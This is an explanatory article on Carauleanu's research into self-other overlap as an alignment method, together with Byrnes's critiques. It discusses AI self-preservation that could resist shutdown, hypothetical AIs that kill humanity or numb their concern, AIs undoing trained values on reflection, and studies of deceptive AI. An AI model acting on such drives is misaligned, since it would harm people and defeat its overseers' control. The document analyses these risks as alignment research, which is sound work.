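# Marc Carauleanu's early work on empathy and AI alignment (2021–2023)

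## The science of empathy that Carauleanu started from

Marc Carauleanu is an AI safety researcher. In a talk he posted to the forum LessWrong in April 2023, he argued that AI agents could come to care about others if their builders copied a feature of human empathy. When someone watches another person in pain, part of the watcher's brain activity resembles what it would be if the pain were their own. Researchers use the term "self-other overlap" for this similarity between how the brain represents something happening to oneself and how it represents the same thing happening to someone else. Carauleanu proposed inducing the same overlap in artificial agents, so that an agent's drive to protect itself would extend to protecting people. He later led a team working on the idea at the company AE Studio, according to his profile at the Foresight Institute.

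Carauleanu wanted to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend without harming people. His first experiments used reinforcement learning (RL) agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to collect more reward, a number assigned by the designer's code. For example, an agent that earns a point for reaching food gets better at reaching food. The reward takes others' welfare into account only if the designer includes it, and nobody knows how to express that welfare as a number that stays accurate when an agent is trained to maximize it. Human empathy is appealing for this reason, because concern for others seems to rely on mechanisms that people already have for looking after themselves.

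Carauleanu came to this work from outside the established safety groups. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) payout report lists a $2,491 grant to him, the smallest of the round, with a payout date of 2 April 2021. The grant was for a paper or blog post on cognitive and evolutionary insights for alignment. Evan Hubinger, who wrote it up, called the grant "somewhat speculative" because the fund's managers barely knew the applicant, but he liked the question of what evolutionary pressures had led people to value others for their own sake. He reasoned that evolution is the only real example of a less-than-human optimisation process producing a human-level optimiser. Carauleanu was to work with Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea, whom he later credited with inspiring him to look into this neglected direction.

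That summer he held a fellowship at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, where he studied how to reduce the risk of deception by AI systems. In December 2021 Carauleanu published a LessWrong post asking whether safety researchers should rely on the speed prior, a bias towards programs that need little computation. Some researchers hoped such a bias would penalise deception, because they thought scheming takes extra steps. In 2022 he joined the student researcher programme of the Center for AI Safety, which funded half of the research behind the talk, and Matthias Rolf supervised him. He adapted the talk's review of empathy science from a lecture by Christian Keysers of the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience, so Keysers's view of the field is a good guide to what Carauleanu took from it.

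### The perception-action mechanism

The theory at the centre of that review is the perception-action mechanism, or PAM, which Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal proposed in 2002. Psychologists then disagreed about whether empathy was an emotion, an act of imagination or a conditioned reflex, but Preston and de Waal thought the data were much clearer than the definitions. In one experiment from the 1960s, a rat pressed a bar to lower another rat that was hanging, distressed, in a harness. In another, rhesus monkeys learned to pull two chains for food, and the experimenters then wired the chain that gave more food so that it also shocked another monkey in plain view. Two-thirds of the monkeys switched to the other chain, even though this halved their rewards. Of the rest, one stopped pulling either chain for five days and another for twelve.

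Suppose a woman sees a friend shut his finger in a door. In Preston and de Waal's account, if she is paying attention, the sight automatically activates her own representations of pain, of the situation and of the friend. She has built these up from experience, including hurting her own fingers. Once active, they prime or set off the associated bodily responses, so she winces and her heart rate changes, unless something inhibits the response. Her behavior may then match his state, as when she becomes distressed herself, or help him, as when she fetches ice. Preston and de Waal expected matching responses to appear earlier in life and with less learning than helpful ones.

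They defined empathy broadly, as any process in which attending to another's state produces in the observer a state that fits the other's situation better than it fits the observer's own. This definition groups emotional contagion, sympathy and helping together because they share a first step. *Why help others?*, a 2023 review of rodent and early-childhood research, describes that step in the same words as Carauleanu. In its account, the nervous system maps information about the other individual onto the observer's own representations and generates "self-other overlap".

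The theory holds that an observer understands others by reusing her own representations, so it predicts that empathy should increase with the other individual's similarity and familiarity, the observer's own experience of the same trouble, and the vividness of the signal. Rats' behavior fits this pattern. A rat reacts to another rat's shock even if it has never been shocked itself, reacts more strongly if it has, and reacts most strongly if its own earlier shocks coincided with the other rat's.

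The phrase "unless inhibited" matters because adults do not burst into tears whenever a stranger does. Preston and de Waal attribute this partly to the prefrontal cortex and partly to a growing separation between representations of self and other. Later theorists gave control a larger role. *Neural network dynamics underlying the bottom-up perception and top-down regulation processes*, a 2025 paper, places PAM at the start of a line of models, with a 2008 model by Decety and Meyer as an early successor. That model treats automatic sharing of feeling as one of three components.

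### How researchers measure overlap

Most of the brain evidence concerns pain, which experimenters can deliver in calibrated doses. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, often about three millimetres on a side. In a simple test for overlap, researchers scan a person in pain, scan the same person watching someone else in pain, and see which regions respond both times. Studies repeatedly find two such regions: the anterior insula, a patch of folded cortex deep behind the temple, and a stretch of the cingulate cortex near the midline.

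That test is loose, because each voxel contains many neurons and different ones could be responding on the two occasions. A stricter test compares activity patterns across many voxels. Researchers train a classifier, a pattern-recognition program, to distinguish pain from no pain in scans of the person's own experience. They then run it on scans of the same person watching someone else. If it still does better than chance, the activity patterns for the two experiences partly overlap.

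Either way, the result is a correlation. Keysers's group tried to test for causation. The insula and cingulate lie too deep for the usual non-invasive stimulation, so the group targeted the primary somatosensory cortex, a strip near the surface that maps touch body part by body part. Gallo, Paracampo and colleagues (2018), in *The causal role of the somatosensory cortex in prosocial behaviour*, first scanned 25 volunteers as they rated electric shocks to their own right hands, and located the areas whose activity tracked felt pain. Other volunteers then watched videos of an accomplice of the experimenters. In some videos, a belt hit the accomplice's hand and only the hand's reaction was visible. In others, the accomplice took an electric shock and the face showed how much it hurt. On every trial, the viewer had €6 and could give up some of it to make the next stimulus milder, keeping the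 rest.

People gave a little over €2 on average in both conditions, and more when the pain looked worse. In 32 participants (the team excluded four), electrical activity in the hand area, recorded from the scalp, explained part of the variation in donations. In another 18, of whom the team excluded three, magnetic pulses over the hand area disrupted the link between the pain shown and the money given, but only for videos where the hand was the sole clue. In a third experiment, weak electrical currents disrupted people's judgements of how much pain they were seeing.

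This is stronger evidence than a scan alone, but it supports a narrower claim than "empathy causes helping". Gallo and colleagues conclude that the shared activity helps people accurately estimate pain from the sight of a flinching hand, and that they use this estimate in their decision. Someone who wanted the accomplice to suffer would need an accurate estimate just as much. Fifteen people is also a small sample for a causal claim. A later study from the same group, *Neural mechanisms of costly helping in the general population and mirror-pain synesthetes* (Ioumpa, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), compared people who say they feel others' pain in their own bodies with people who do not. Donations rose more steeply with the observed pain in the first group, which at least links the felt side of overlap to how much people donate.

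### The kidney donors

Carauleanu later relied on a study of people who had given a kidney to a stranger, which fewer than 350 Americans do each year. *Extraordinary Altruists Exhibit Enhanced Self–Other Overlap in Neural Responses to Distress* (2018), by Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues at Georgetown University, compared brain scans of 25 donors and 27 matched controls. In the anterior insula, the donors' responses to their own distress and to another person's overlapped more than the controls' did, both during pain and during the fearful wait before it.

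The same team then applied the stricter test to the scans in *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* (O'Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues, 2019). Each participant briefly met a woman, in fact a trained confederate, and then lay in the scanner watching live video of her hand while a device pressed painfully on her thumbnail. Before a second round, the researchers told participants to imagine how she felt. In a third round, the device pressed on the participants' own thumbs. Tones signalled what was coming, so the researchers could measure several seconds of dread as well as the pain itself.

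Without any instruction, the donors' patterns of brain activity for their own pain and for the stranger's pain were more alike than the controls' were, in the right anterior insula, the cingulate and a region that helps organise movement. When participants were asked to empathise, the controls matched the donors on pain, but a difference remained on fearful anticipation, where the donors' patterns were still more alike. So part of what sets donors apart seems to be that they empathise without being asked.

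The second paper examines the same 52 people as the first in more detail, so it is not a replication. The donors were studied after they had donated, so it is unclear whether the overlap led them to give, whether giving (or surgery) changed them, or whether a third trait produced both. Donors also needed about 40 pounds per square inch of pressure to report the pain that controls reported at 26. The researchers had not expected this difference, but the results held after a statistical correction for it. The two groups rated the stranger's pain similarly. O'Connell and colleagues also acknowledge a dissenting 2016 study by Krishnan and others, which found separable brain patterns for felt and observed pain.

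Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, discuss the donor findings alongside studies in which people with psychopathic traits show reduced overlap in response to pain. They suggest that the degree of overlap may influence how readily someone deceives, as well as how readily someone helps. Their suggestion about deception combines results from separate studies of different groups, and the donor experiment did not measure lying.

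### Sharing a feeling and wanting to help

A brain with complete overlap between self and other would be bad at helping, because it could not tell who was hurt. Empathy also needs a self-other distinction, so that the brain represents the other person's experience as theirs. Preston and de Waal used this distinction to separate empathy from emotional contagion, in which the observer catches a feeling without keeping track of where it came from. *The neural mediators of kindness-based meditation*, a theoretical paper, draws on nearly two decades of social psychology to argue that too much overlap leaves people absorbed in their own distress, so they withdraw from the victim. Young children do something similar when they see someone upset and climb into a parent's lap for comfort. Several studies have found that children who can recognise themselves in a mirror are more likely to help later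 on.

Withdrawal makes sense if the motive is to end one's own discomfort, because leaving the room works as well as helping and is usually easier. A rat that saw another receiving shocks also withdrew, retreating to the far corner and crouching there. The brain-imaging study *Empathic concern drives costly altruism* compared this motive with concern for the other person in a task where people paid to reduce a stranger's pain, and found that concern drove their decisions to pay. Concern is distinct from resonance, though resonating with someone is one effective way of coming to care about them.

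A brain scan showing overlap therefore does not establish the motive. The anterior insula also responds to salient things in general, so shared activity there may partly reflect that pain grabs attention whoever has it. Stronger evidence comes from a 2013 study that Keysers co-wrote, in which the offenders with psychopathy had a low response to other people's pain that rose almost to normal when the researchers told them to empathise. This suggests that they lack something other than the capacity for overlap. *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, a review of 32 fMRI studies, links altruism to a distributed network that includes areas for assigning value to outcomes and for taking another's perspective. Anyone who wants to build altruism from overlap has to supply the rest of that network or show that it is unnecessary.

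### The trouble with mirror neurons

Part of the evidence in Carauleanu's talk came from the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, and was tied to the much more contentious research on mirror neurons. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines these as neurons that respond both when an individual performs an act, such as grasping, and when that individual watches another perform it. Researchers first described them in macaques in 1992. The cells exist, but researchers dispute what they do, because theorists soon made them the basis of action understanding, language, imitation and empathy, and blamed autism on their failure.

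Much of that has held up poorly. The neuroscientist Gregory Hickok concluded that the data rule out any strong form of the mirror-neuron theory of speech perception. Quanta Magazine's *Overexposure Distorted the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024) recounts how a wider backlash followed and the cells largely dropped out of scientific discussion. The encyclopedia's entry, *Mirror Neurons*, reports that recent research has not consistently supported the "broken mirror" account of autism. Heyes and Catmur reviewed a decade of work in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* (2022) and found that mirror-neuron areas contribute to low-level processing, such as telling one type of grip from another, but not to inferring what the actor intends. Among the proponents, Bonini, Rotunno and colleagues grant in *Mirror neurons 30 years later* that the cells' origin and function are debated, but maintain that several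 species map others' actions, emotions and sensations onto circuits they use for their own.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how brain algorithms might bear on AI, warned in his comments on the talk against taking the premotor data at face value, and linked to his post "Quick notes on 'mirror neurons'". Carauleanu agreed that mirror neurons are problematic theoretically and empirically, and said he had avoided that framing for this reason. He interpreted the premotor data, and most other overlap data, under the definition that Byrnes's post labels (A). Neither man restated the definition in the exchange, but Carauleanu evidently thought it allowed him to use the data without accepting the larger theory.

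Carauleanu was mostly justified in setting aside the dispute over mirror neurons. PAM is a claim about representations at whatever level the brain holds them, its central idea goes back to Theodor Lipps in 1903, and the insula findings do not depend on any particular cell in the premotor cortex. But one part of the dispute still matters to his work, because researchers disagree about how far mirror responses are inborn and how far individuals acquire them by learning to associate what they see with what they do. If the overlap is learned, further learning might undo it, and Byrnes raised a version of that objection in the same thread. Carauleanu later became less cautious about the framing, and by December 2024 he and his colleagues were citing mirror neuron theory alongside PAM as support for the link between overlap and empathy.

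## The April 2023 talk: argument, experiments and first criticisms

Carauleanu gave his talk at the AI Safety Europe Retreat, which ran in Berlin from 30 March to 2 April 2023, and posted it to LessWrong on 3 April. According to *What I learned at the AI Safety Europe Retreat*, a student's account, around 70 people attended, most of whom already worked on technical AI safety. Participants filled an empty schedule with their own sessions, so the talk was closer to a progress report among colleagues than to a reviewed paper. The post contains only links to a video and slides, a one-paragraph description and some acknowledgements. Carauleanu explained much of his reasoning only in the comments, when Steven Byrnes pressed him on it.

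After reviewing the science of empathy, he argued that self-other overlap could help avert an existential catastrophe, such as an AI system killing everyone. The description and the comments together give four premises:

1. Developers can induce self-other overlap in any kind of model. Carauleanu called the approach "model agnostic".
2. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself in existence.
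3. If the agent represents other people much as it represents itself, its drive to preserve itself extends to them. Carauleanu called this "other-preservation".
4. The agent will want the agents it creates, including improved versions of itself, to share these preferences. He called this "sub-agent stability".

If all four hold, a powerful AI and its successors have an incentive not to kill people, and nobody has to express human welfare as a number. The argument also relies on the AI's determination to stay in existence, which safety researchers usually treat as a danger because such an AI might resist being switched off.

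### Overlap and self-preservation

The claim that overlap is possible in any model is easy to accept if it is only about representations. In any neural network, a researcher can compare the internal activity for two inputs that differ only in whether they concern the model or someone else, and training can in principle shrink the difference. But "self" means different things in different systems. A game-playing agent has a position on a board and its own reward, while a language model has little beyond the text it is processing. A model could also have the overlap without counterparts to the rest of the brain network that altruism relies on in people.

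The premise about self-preservation is standard in AI safety. Researchers call an aim "instrumentally convergent" if it is useful for so many goals that agents with very different goals would all pursue it. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee cannot do so once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on. But the robot's survival matters here as a means of getting coffee, and a bystander's survival usually does not help with that. If the robot chooses actions by how much they contribute to its goal, its resemblance to the bystander gives it no reason to protect him.

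Byrnes later made a related point in the comments under his post *Against empathy-by-default*, which names Carauleanu among the people whose view he disputes. He argued that people's brains are good at noticing whether the reason for liking one thing also applies to another. In his example, someone who enjoys the feeling of a fork sliding into tofu can reasonably expect to enjoy the same thing with feta, which has a similar texture. But if she picks up tofu only because she likes the taste, the similar texture gives her no reason to pick up feta.

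Carauleanu's argument therefore seems to require an agent that values its own survival directly, as people do, and the instrumental argument does not show that an AI would do so. The drive must also be strong, because an AI that developers had made indifferent to its own shutdown would have little self-preservation to extend to anyone else.

### From similar representations to wanting people preserved

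The argument depends mostly on the step from "the agent represents us similarly" to "the agent wants us preserved". In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2023) described a mechanism that could support this step, in which empathy begins as a kind of overgeneralisation. A brain cannot experience the reward of every possible situation, so it learns a reward model, which predicts reward from the representation of a situation. If "I am eating" and "she is eating" have nearly the same representation, the model will tend to predict a similar reward for both. An agent with a purely selfish reward could then end up pleased when someone else eats.

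How much value carries over depends on more than the degree of overlap. Take the simplest case, where the agent's predicted value V is a weighted sum of the activity in its network. Write h for the list of activities and w for the weights. Then:

V(self) − V(other) = w · (h_self − h_other)

Greater overlap shrinks the difference in brackets, but a large weight can still turn a small difference into a large gap in value. In a network of 100 units, for example, 99 might respond identically whether the agent or a human is in danger, while the last responds only when the agent is. The overlap would be nearly complete by most measures, but if the last unit had most of the weight, the agent would care a great deal about its own danger and hardly at all about the human's. The gap is certain to vanish only when the two representations are identical, and then the agent cannot tell who is in danger.

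In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes accepts that thinking about his friend Ahmed eating tofu activates some of the same neurons as thinking about eating it himself, such as those that encode the idea of tofu, and he expects that overlap to last. But he denies that it makes him want Ahmed to have tofu, partly because he expects learning to correct any value that spills over. He had already raised this objection about learning in response to the talk.

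Overlap may also serve a purpose unrelated to concern. Mafessoni and Lachmann (2019) describe the view that it helps people work out what others are doing or feeling, and an AI could likewise use its representation of itself to predict people. Byrnes calls the ability "empathetic simulation" and notes that it can accompany any motive, including that of a torturer who imagines herself in her victim's place to hurt him more effectively. A commenter under his post gave the milder example of smiling as he vividly imagines his opponent's dismay when he turns a strategy game around at the last minute.

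Even if the drive did carry over, it is unclear what an AI would try to preserve. A program might need only a stored copy that someone can run again to stay in existence, but few people would accept a stored record of themselves as survival. An AI could also keep people alive in conditions they would hate. This does not refute Carauleanu, who was arguing mainly about extinction, but other-preservation would cover much less than alignment does.

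### Byrnes's three counter-stories

Byrnes was "very much in favor" of studying the subject, but he thought the theory of how it would help was too simple. He took Carauleanu to be saying that an AI that suffers when people suffer, and is happy when they are happy, will make people happier. He then gave three equally plausible stories in which the same AI leads to a bad outcome.

In one, the AI suffers whenever it sees a human suffering, so it painlessly kills all humans. People reason similarly, out of compassion, when they ask a vet to put down a dog in pain. If the AI had other-preservation, that would count against this plan. But overlap could carry over a dislike of pain as well as a drive to survive, and the two would then conflict. The four premises don't establish which would be stronger.

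In another story, the AI learns to control its attention so that human suffering no longer sets off the unpleasant reaction. Byrnes compared this to compassion fatigue, the numbness that can come from caring for people in distress. This is probably the best supported of the three, because people and rats already withdraw from others' distress when withdrawing is easier than helping. A commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* added that ignoring someone's feelings has almost no downside if that person has no power. That would make the problem worse as AI systems become more powerful, since they would have less practical need to track how people feel.

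In the last story, the AI empathises with imaginary friends or cartoon characters who are always very happy. It finds them so much more satisfying than real people that it painlessly ends humanity to spend its time on them. Byrnes pointed to teddy bears and films as evidence that people readily empathise with things that feel nothing. An AI could invent such characters far more easily than it could make eight billion people happy.

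Carauleanu agreed that his account was simplistic and that he should have been more explicit about its main uncertainties. He said he had mentioned throughout the talk that overlap is not enough, and that developers must still ensure that an agent's incentives as a whole favour good outcomes. In his view, overlap creates incentives for other-preservation and sub-agent stability, but these protect people only if competing incentives do not override them. He thought this problem was tractable and said this was one of his main reasons for finding the research promising. He did not explain in the thread how to solve it.

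Byrnes answered that his stories involved no competing incentives, because the AI in each one acts on the incentive that overlap itself creates. Carauleanu replied that he had meant any incentive that competes with the good ones, including bad incentives that overlap creates. Byrnes thought this was an odd use of the term. He offered the analogy of a water company that gives customers a gift card whenever they use less water than the month before. The company hopes that people will use less each month, but a household can also waste water in odd months so that its usage always falls in even ones. A household that alternates between 30 units and 10 earns a card every second month, while one that uses a steady 10 earns nothing. Byrnes would call this one incentive that encourages two behaviors.

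He described the disagreement as one of terminology, but it affects what developers should do. If the bad behavior came from a separate incentive, they could strengthen overlap until it outweighed that incentive. If overlap produces both the good and the bad behavior, strengthening it strengthens both, just as a bigger gift card makes wasting water more worthwhile. Developers would then have to change what the incentive rewards or add other constraints, such as a separate rule against killing. Byrnes has the stronger argument here. Carauleanu's concession that overlap is not enough is compatible with that argument, but it means that preventing catastrophe would depend mostly on those other measures.

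Millidge, who was more optimistic than Byrnes about how easily empathy arises, also warned that it is "not a silver bullet". Most people have empathy, yet people have still waged war and treated outsiders cruelly.

### Whether successors would inherit the disposition

The argument for sub-agent stability is that an AI that wants people to survive has a reason to build the same concern into any replacement it designs. It can foresee that a replacement indifferent to people might let them die, which would be a bad outcome by its own standards. The same reasoning applies when the AI upgrades itself.

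This argument is sound but limited. It applies to any preference, so an AI that wanted to ignore people in pain would have the same reason to pass that preference on. An AI might also want to pass on a preference without knowing how, and if it cannot reliably align its successors, it could fail just as human developers might.

In a later LessWrong discussion of self-other overlap training, one commenter argued that a highly capable AI would know it is not the same as other people, whatever its training had done to its representations. Once it could reflect on its own goals, it might keep the habits it had learned from the training, or it might deliberately undo them. Another participant objected that this would make it impossible to align any AI that can modify itself. The first commenter replied that this was one of many difficulties, and that developers would have to estimate which methods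 were more likely to survive reflection.

The two arguments are compatible because they make different assumptions about what overlap gives the AI. If overlap makes the AI prefer that people survive, it has a reason to protect that preference when it rewrites itself. If overlap gives it only a reflex, or makes it confuse itself with others, it may treat the effect as an error and correct it. So sub-agent stability cannot make up for a weakness in the earlier claim that overlapping representations give the AI a motive.

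### The gridworld experiments

The talk also included experiments. In the description, Carauleanu says he presents evidence of PAM emerging in RL agents and then a way of inducing it. He left the details to the video and slides, and the text of the post does not give the agents' reward, the network design, the measure of overlap, the method of inducing PAM or any numerical results. The method may not be the one his team published in 2024.

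Another LessWrong user's comment mentions that the experiments used a toy neural network and 3x3 gridworlds. A gridworld is a board of squares on which a simulated agent typically moves one square at a time. Two agents on different squares of a 3x3 board can be arranged in only 72 ways, so even a small network could learn a separate response to each. Researchers can often predict what will happen in such a world without running the simulation.

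For PAM to emerge in these agents, training would have to produce the overlap without anyone building it in. This would be interesting, but it could happen simply because the board and the network are small. On such a small board, "I am next to the food" and "the other agent is next to the food" are similar inputs, and a small network may process them similarly because it has few units. The overlap would then be no evidence of concern for the other agent.

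The commenter found the early results "suggestive" but had skimmed much of the talk because the experiments did not address the question they cared about most, which was whether Carauleanu could raise or lower some measure of empathy without changing unrelated measures much. The commenter also asked for larger experiments, since results from a 3x3 board may not carry over to the real world.

The requested intervention would address the main weakness of a correlation. If agents with more overlap also share more food, the overlap might cause the sharing, but longer training might also cause both. A researcher could separate these explanations by increasing the overlap in one trained agent while leaving its training otherwise unchanged. If the agent then shares more, and shares less when the researcher reduces the overlap, the overlap probably affects its behavior.

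The unrelated measures guard against a different mistake. An agent with a damaged network might leave food for its partner because it can no longer find the food, and it would look generous in a test that counted only how much the partner ate. Damage becomes a much less likely explanation if the agent still finds food as quickly and predicts its partner's moves as well as before.

Yoshida and Man (2024) used a design of this kind in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*. Each agent they trained had to keep an internal state in balance, much as an animal regulates its energy. Some agents could only observe a partner's internal state, while others had an internal state that depended on the partner's. Because the experimenters control this link, they can test whether knowing about a partner's distress is enough to make an agent help, or whether the distress must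 also affect the agent. An experiment on Carauleanu's agents would need to distinguish between the same two possibilities.

Carauleanu ended the talk by discussing how to extend the approach to language models. In 2024 Carauleanu and colleagues reported that overlap training made a language model much less deceptive with no observed loss of general task performance. That experiment came closer to what the commenter had asked for, although it tested honesty rather than any wish to keep people alive.

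## The objection that learning would erase the overlap

Beren Millidge's idea that predictions of reward spill over from oneself to similar others began as an explanation of why empathy exists. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, he argued that mammals get empathy as a by-product of learning to predict reward. Many researchers instead assume that empathy is a special ability, which evolved because animals that return favours do better than animals that don't.

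Millidge expects overlap because a brain without it would need two versions of every concept, such as "eating, when I do it" and "eating, when someone else does it". That would take at least twice the storage and twice the experience to learn. He notes that his theory is very similar to the perception-action mechanism (PAM), but adds the claim that nothing special had to evolve. He cites the finding that people empathise less with a species the longer ago its ancestors split from ours. But PAM also predicts more empathy for similar others, so this finding can't show whether empathy comes by default.

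Carauleanu reported that overlap emerged in his agents, which fits Millidge's account, but his position doesn't depend on this because he also presented a way to induce overlap in an agent that had none. Millidge thought developers might strengthen the natural effect, for instance by editing an agent's representations so that it represents people more like itself. Either way, the overlap has to survive as the agent keeps learning, and Steven Byrnes argued that it would not.

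### A forecast that keeps failing

Byrnes had raised this objection with Millidge, using chocolate as an example, and he raised it again in his comments on Carauleanu's talk. He argued that the spillover is an error for the learning algorithm. The agent predicts a reward when someone else is about to eat, no reward arrives, and the algorithm exists to correct such errors.

When Carauleanu disagreed, Byrnes gave him an example with numbers. It uses a reward function R, which gives the reward an agent receives now, and a value function V, which is the agent's learned forecast of reward to come. The agent starts with these values:

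- V(I am about to eat a cookie) = 10
- V(Joe is about to eat a cookie) = 2
- R(I am eating a cookie) = 10
- R(Joe is eating a cookie) = 0

The 2 is the spillover. At this stage the agent is pleased to see Joe reach for a cookie. Byrnes assumed that it learns by temporal-difference (TD) learning, which corrects a forecast by a fraction of its error:

new V = V + α × (R − V)

The fraction α is the learning rate. (The full rule also includes the reward forecast for whatever happens next, which is zero here because the example ends with the cookie.) If α is 0.5, the value of Joe's cookie falls from 2 to 1 the first time he eats one, then to 0.5, then to 0.25, until the agent assigns almost no value to Joe eating. The value of the agent's own cookie stays at 10 because that forecast was right.

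Brains seem to have an error signal of this kind. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* recounts how Schultz, Dayan and Montague compared recordings from macaques with the predictions of TD learning. Most of the dopamine neurons fired more when a reward was unexpected, less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and at their usual rate when a reward came as expected. The drop in firing after a missing reward is the signal that would gradually reduce the value of Joe's cookie.

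### What the overlap changes

Byrnes's numerical example has the two values as separate entries in a table, so correcting one doesn't change the other. His objection still holds when the overlap is added to the example, though leaving it out may seem unfair to Carauleanu, who proposed that the agent represents the two situations in nearly the same way.

Suppose the agent's network has two features. One is active whenever anybody is about to eat a cookie, and the other only when the agent is. The value of a situation is again a weighted sum, here the total of the weights on its active features. Byrnes's starting values correspond to a weight of 2 on the shared feature and 8 on the "self" feature. TD learning moves the shared weight to 0 and the self weight to 10, and the agent then predicts both rewards perfectly.

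The overlap slows the fall in the value of Joe's cookie. Each time Joe eats, the shared weight falls, which also lowers the forecast for the agent's own cookie. The next time the agent eats, it gets more than it expected and raises both weights, which restores part of the value Joe's cookie had lost. If the two take turns and α is 0.5, the value of Joe's cookie falls by a quarter per round instead of a half, but it still drops to about 0.1 after ten rounds.

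If the overlap is total, there is no self feature and the agent must give both situations the same value. When both happen equally often, its best forecast is 5 for each. Learning can't remove this spillover, but the agent also can't tell who is eating, so it expects only half the reward it will get from its own cookie.

The objection has one gap, which Byrnes mentioned to Millidge but did not pursue. Developers often use regularisation, which penalises a learner for complicated or extreme solutions. Suppose the agent minimises its squared errors on the two cases plus a tenth of the sum of its squared weights. Its forecasts then settle at about 9.2 for its own cookie and 0.8 for Joe's, and more training of the same kind would not remove the 0.8. So some spillover can last if the training method allows slightly wrong forecasts. It is small, though, and a developer who wanted more of it would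 have to accept worse forecasts of everything else.

### Carauleanu's appeal to risk

Carauleanu accepted that agents have an incentive to unlearn the overlap. He pointed out that people do not fully unlearn it and expected the same of AI agents, because stronger incentives would favour keeping it. He suggested attitudes to risk as a possible explanation and linked to a paper on how monkeys value juice.

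His description matches an experiment by Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*. Two monkeys chose between a fixed amount of juice and a gamble with two equally likely amounts. The researchers adjusted the fixed amount until a monkey was indifferent. For a gamble between 0.1 and 0.4 ml, the monkeys wanted more than the average of 0.25 ml to give up the gamble, so they were risk seeking. For a gamble between 0.9 and 1.2 ml, they accepted less than the average, so they were risk averse. A review by Schultz, Carelli and Wightman (2015), *Phasic dopamine signals*, puts the usual switch from risk seeking to risk aversion at 0.4 to 0.6 ml and compares the pattern to the "peanuts effect" in people.

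Carauleanu reasoned that someone who sees a friend about to eat chocolate forecasts a small reward. People seek risk when rewards are small, so the subjective value of taking the bet is high, while the error when no chocolate arrives is low. The subjective value might override the error, and the overlap would survive. The incentive to unlearn the overlap would be stronger at higher stakes. He added that people learn to modulate their empathy, which might prevent some of the errors. Evolution might also have made people more tolerant of risk where empathy is concerned, which would preserve empathy at higher stakes too. He said he was uncertain about all of this.

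Byrnes answered with another cookie example. Someone loves chocolate chip cookies and is indifferent to peanut butter chocolate chip cookies, which look and smell the same. A sign on the buffet says that the cookies there contain peanut butter, and a trusted friend who has just eaten one confirms it. Next to them are brownies, which the person likes a little. As Byrnes understood the hypothesis, a risk seeker would take a cookie in case the sign was wrong and the friend was lying. He argued that anyone would take a brownie instead, because the chance of that is practically zero. It is even more obvious to an observer that a cookie in a friend's mouth is not in their own. Since the observer is not uncertain, a preference for risk would make no difference.

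The mathematics supports Byrnes. A taste for risk changes how much an agent values outcomes that vary, but the agent always gets nothing from Joe's cookie. Its forecast will therefore move towards the subjective value of nothing, however it converts juice or cookies into subjective value.

Risk attitudes could still affect how fast the overlap fades. Stauffer and colleagues also recorded from dopamine neurons as the monkeys received 0.15 ml more or less than the average of a gamble. The extra 0.15 ml produced a much larger response in a middle-sized gamble than in a small or large one, so the brain might learn disproportionately little from a small reward. But unlearning depends on disappointments, and the researchers found no significant pattern of this kind across the neurons they recorded when the monkeys received less than the average. At best, the juice experiments suggest that the overlap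 might fade more slowly when little is at stake.

Carauleanu replied that Byrnes had misread him. He meant that the overlap might survive when the reward predicted from seeing a friend eat is *lower* than the reward obtained. This is hard to reconcile with the dispute, because a prediction that is too low produces a positive error, which would raise the value of the friend's cookie. Learning would erode the overlap when the prediction is too high, as it is with Joe. Carauleanu may have meant something else by the obtained reward, which he described as the reward "of me not eating a cookie".

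Byrnes then asked him to explain the mechanism in terms of V and R, starting from the example with Joe. Carauleanu did not answer in the thread. Byrnes had already proposed, however, that the human brain has special mechanisms that stop it from unlearning the overlap, and that researchers should find out what they are. Carauleanu had agreed, saying this was his intuition too, since overlap had benefits that evolution could favour. He suggested risk tolerance as one candidate, but had no model of how the brain would implement it.

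That agreement weakens his forecast about AI. If people keep their empathy because evolution gave them a mechanism that protects it, their example is no reason to expect an artificial agent to keep its empathy unless somebody builds such a mechanism into it.

### Millidge's defence and Byrnes's longer reply

Millidge first questioned whether the overlap survives in people. In the comments on his post, he pointed out that people become desensitised to things they see often, which he thought was common. He suggested that where empathy does last, the brain may pass the error signal to another region, which checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then issues its own positive or negative reward. Byrnes asked how that region would tell friend from enemy and what it would do with the signal.

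Millidge also conceded to another commenter that strong optimisation would probably eliminate the effect. He still thought the effect could be useful as a natural "hook" for caring about others, which developers could strengthen through training. This is close to Carauleanu's position, in that empathy would not last by default and developers would have to maintain it.

In October 2024 Byrnes set out his case at length in *Against empathy-by-default*. He argued that "I eat tofu" and "Ahmed eats tofu" are as easy to tell apart as tofu and feta, because they differ in who tastes the tofu, who ends up full and who needs to chew. An agent that couldn't separate the two would make terrible predictions, so any capable agent will represent them differently. The learning algorithm can then attach a different value to each.

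This answers Millidge's point about economy. A brain can save space by using one concept of eating for itself and for others while still keeping a record of who eats, and Byrnes's argument depends only on that record. Better models of the world may even make the problem worse for Carauleanu, because they contain finer distinctions.

Byrnes allows that some spillover happens: a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, before learning that it feels like nothing. He also makes an exception for reflexes that take little effort, such as tensing your stomach when you see someone punched. If a movement at the edge of your vision has a 2 per cent chance of preceding a real punch, it makes sense to tense every time and to learn very little from the many false alarms. This resembles Carauleanu's idea that the overlap survives at low stakes, but it rests on the harm from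 a missed punch instead of a taste for risk. It also explains only reflexes of this kind, and Byrnes doubts that a reflex could account for people submitting to torture out of empathy.

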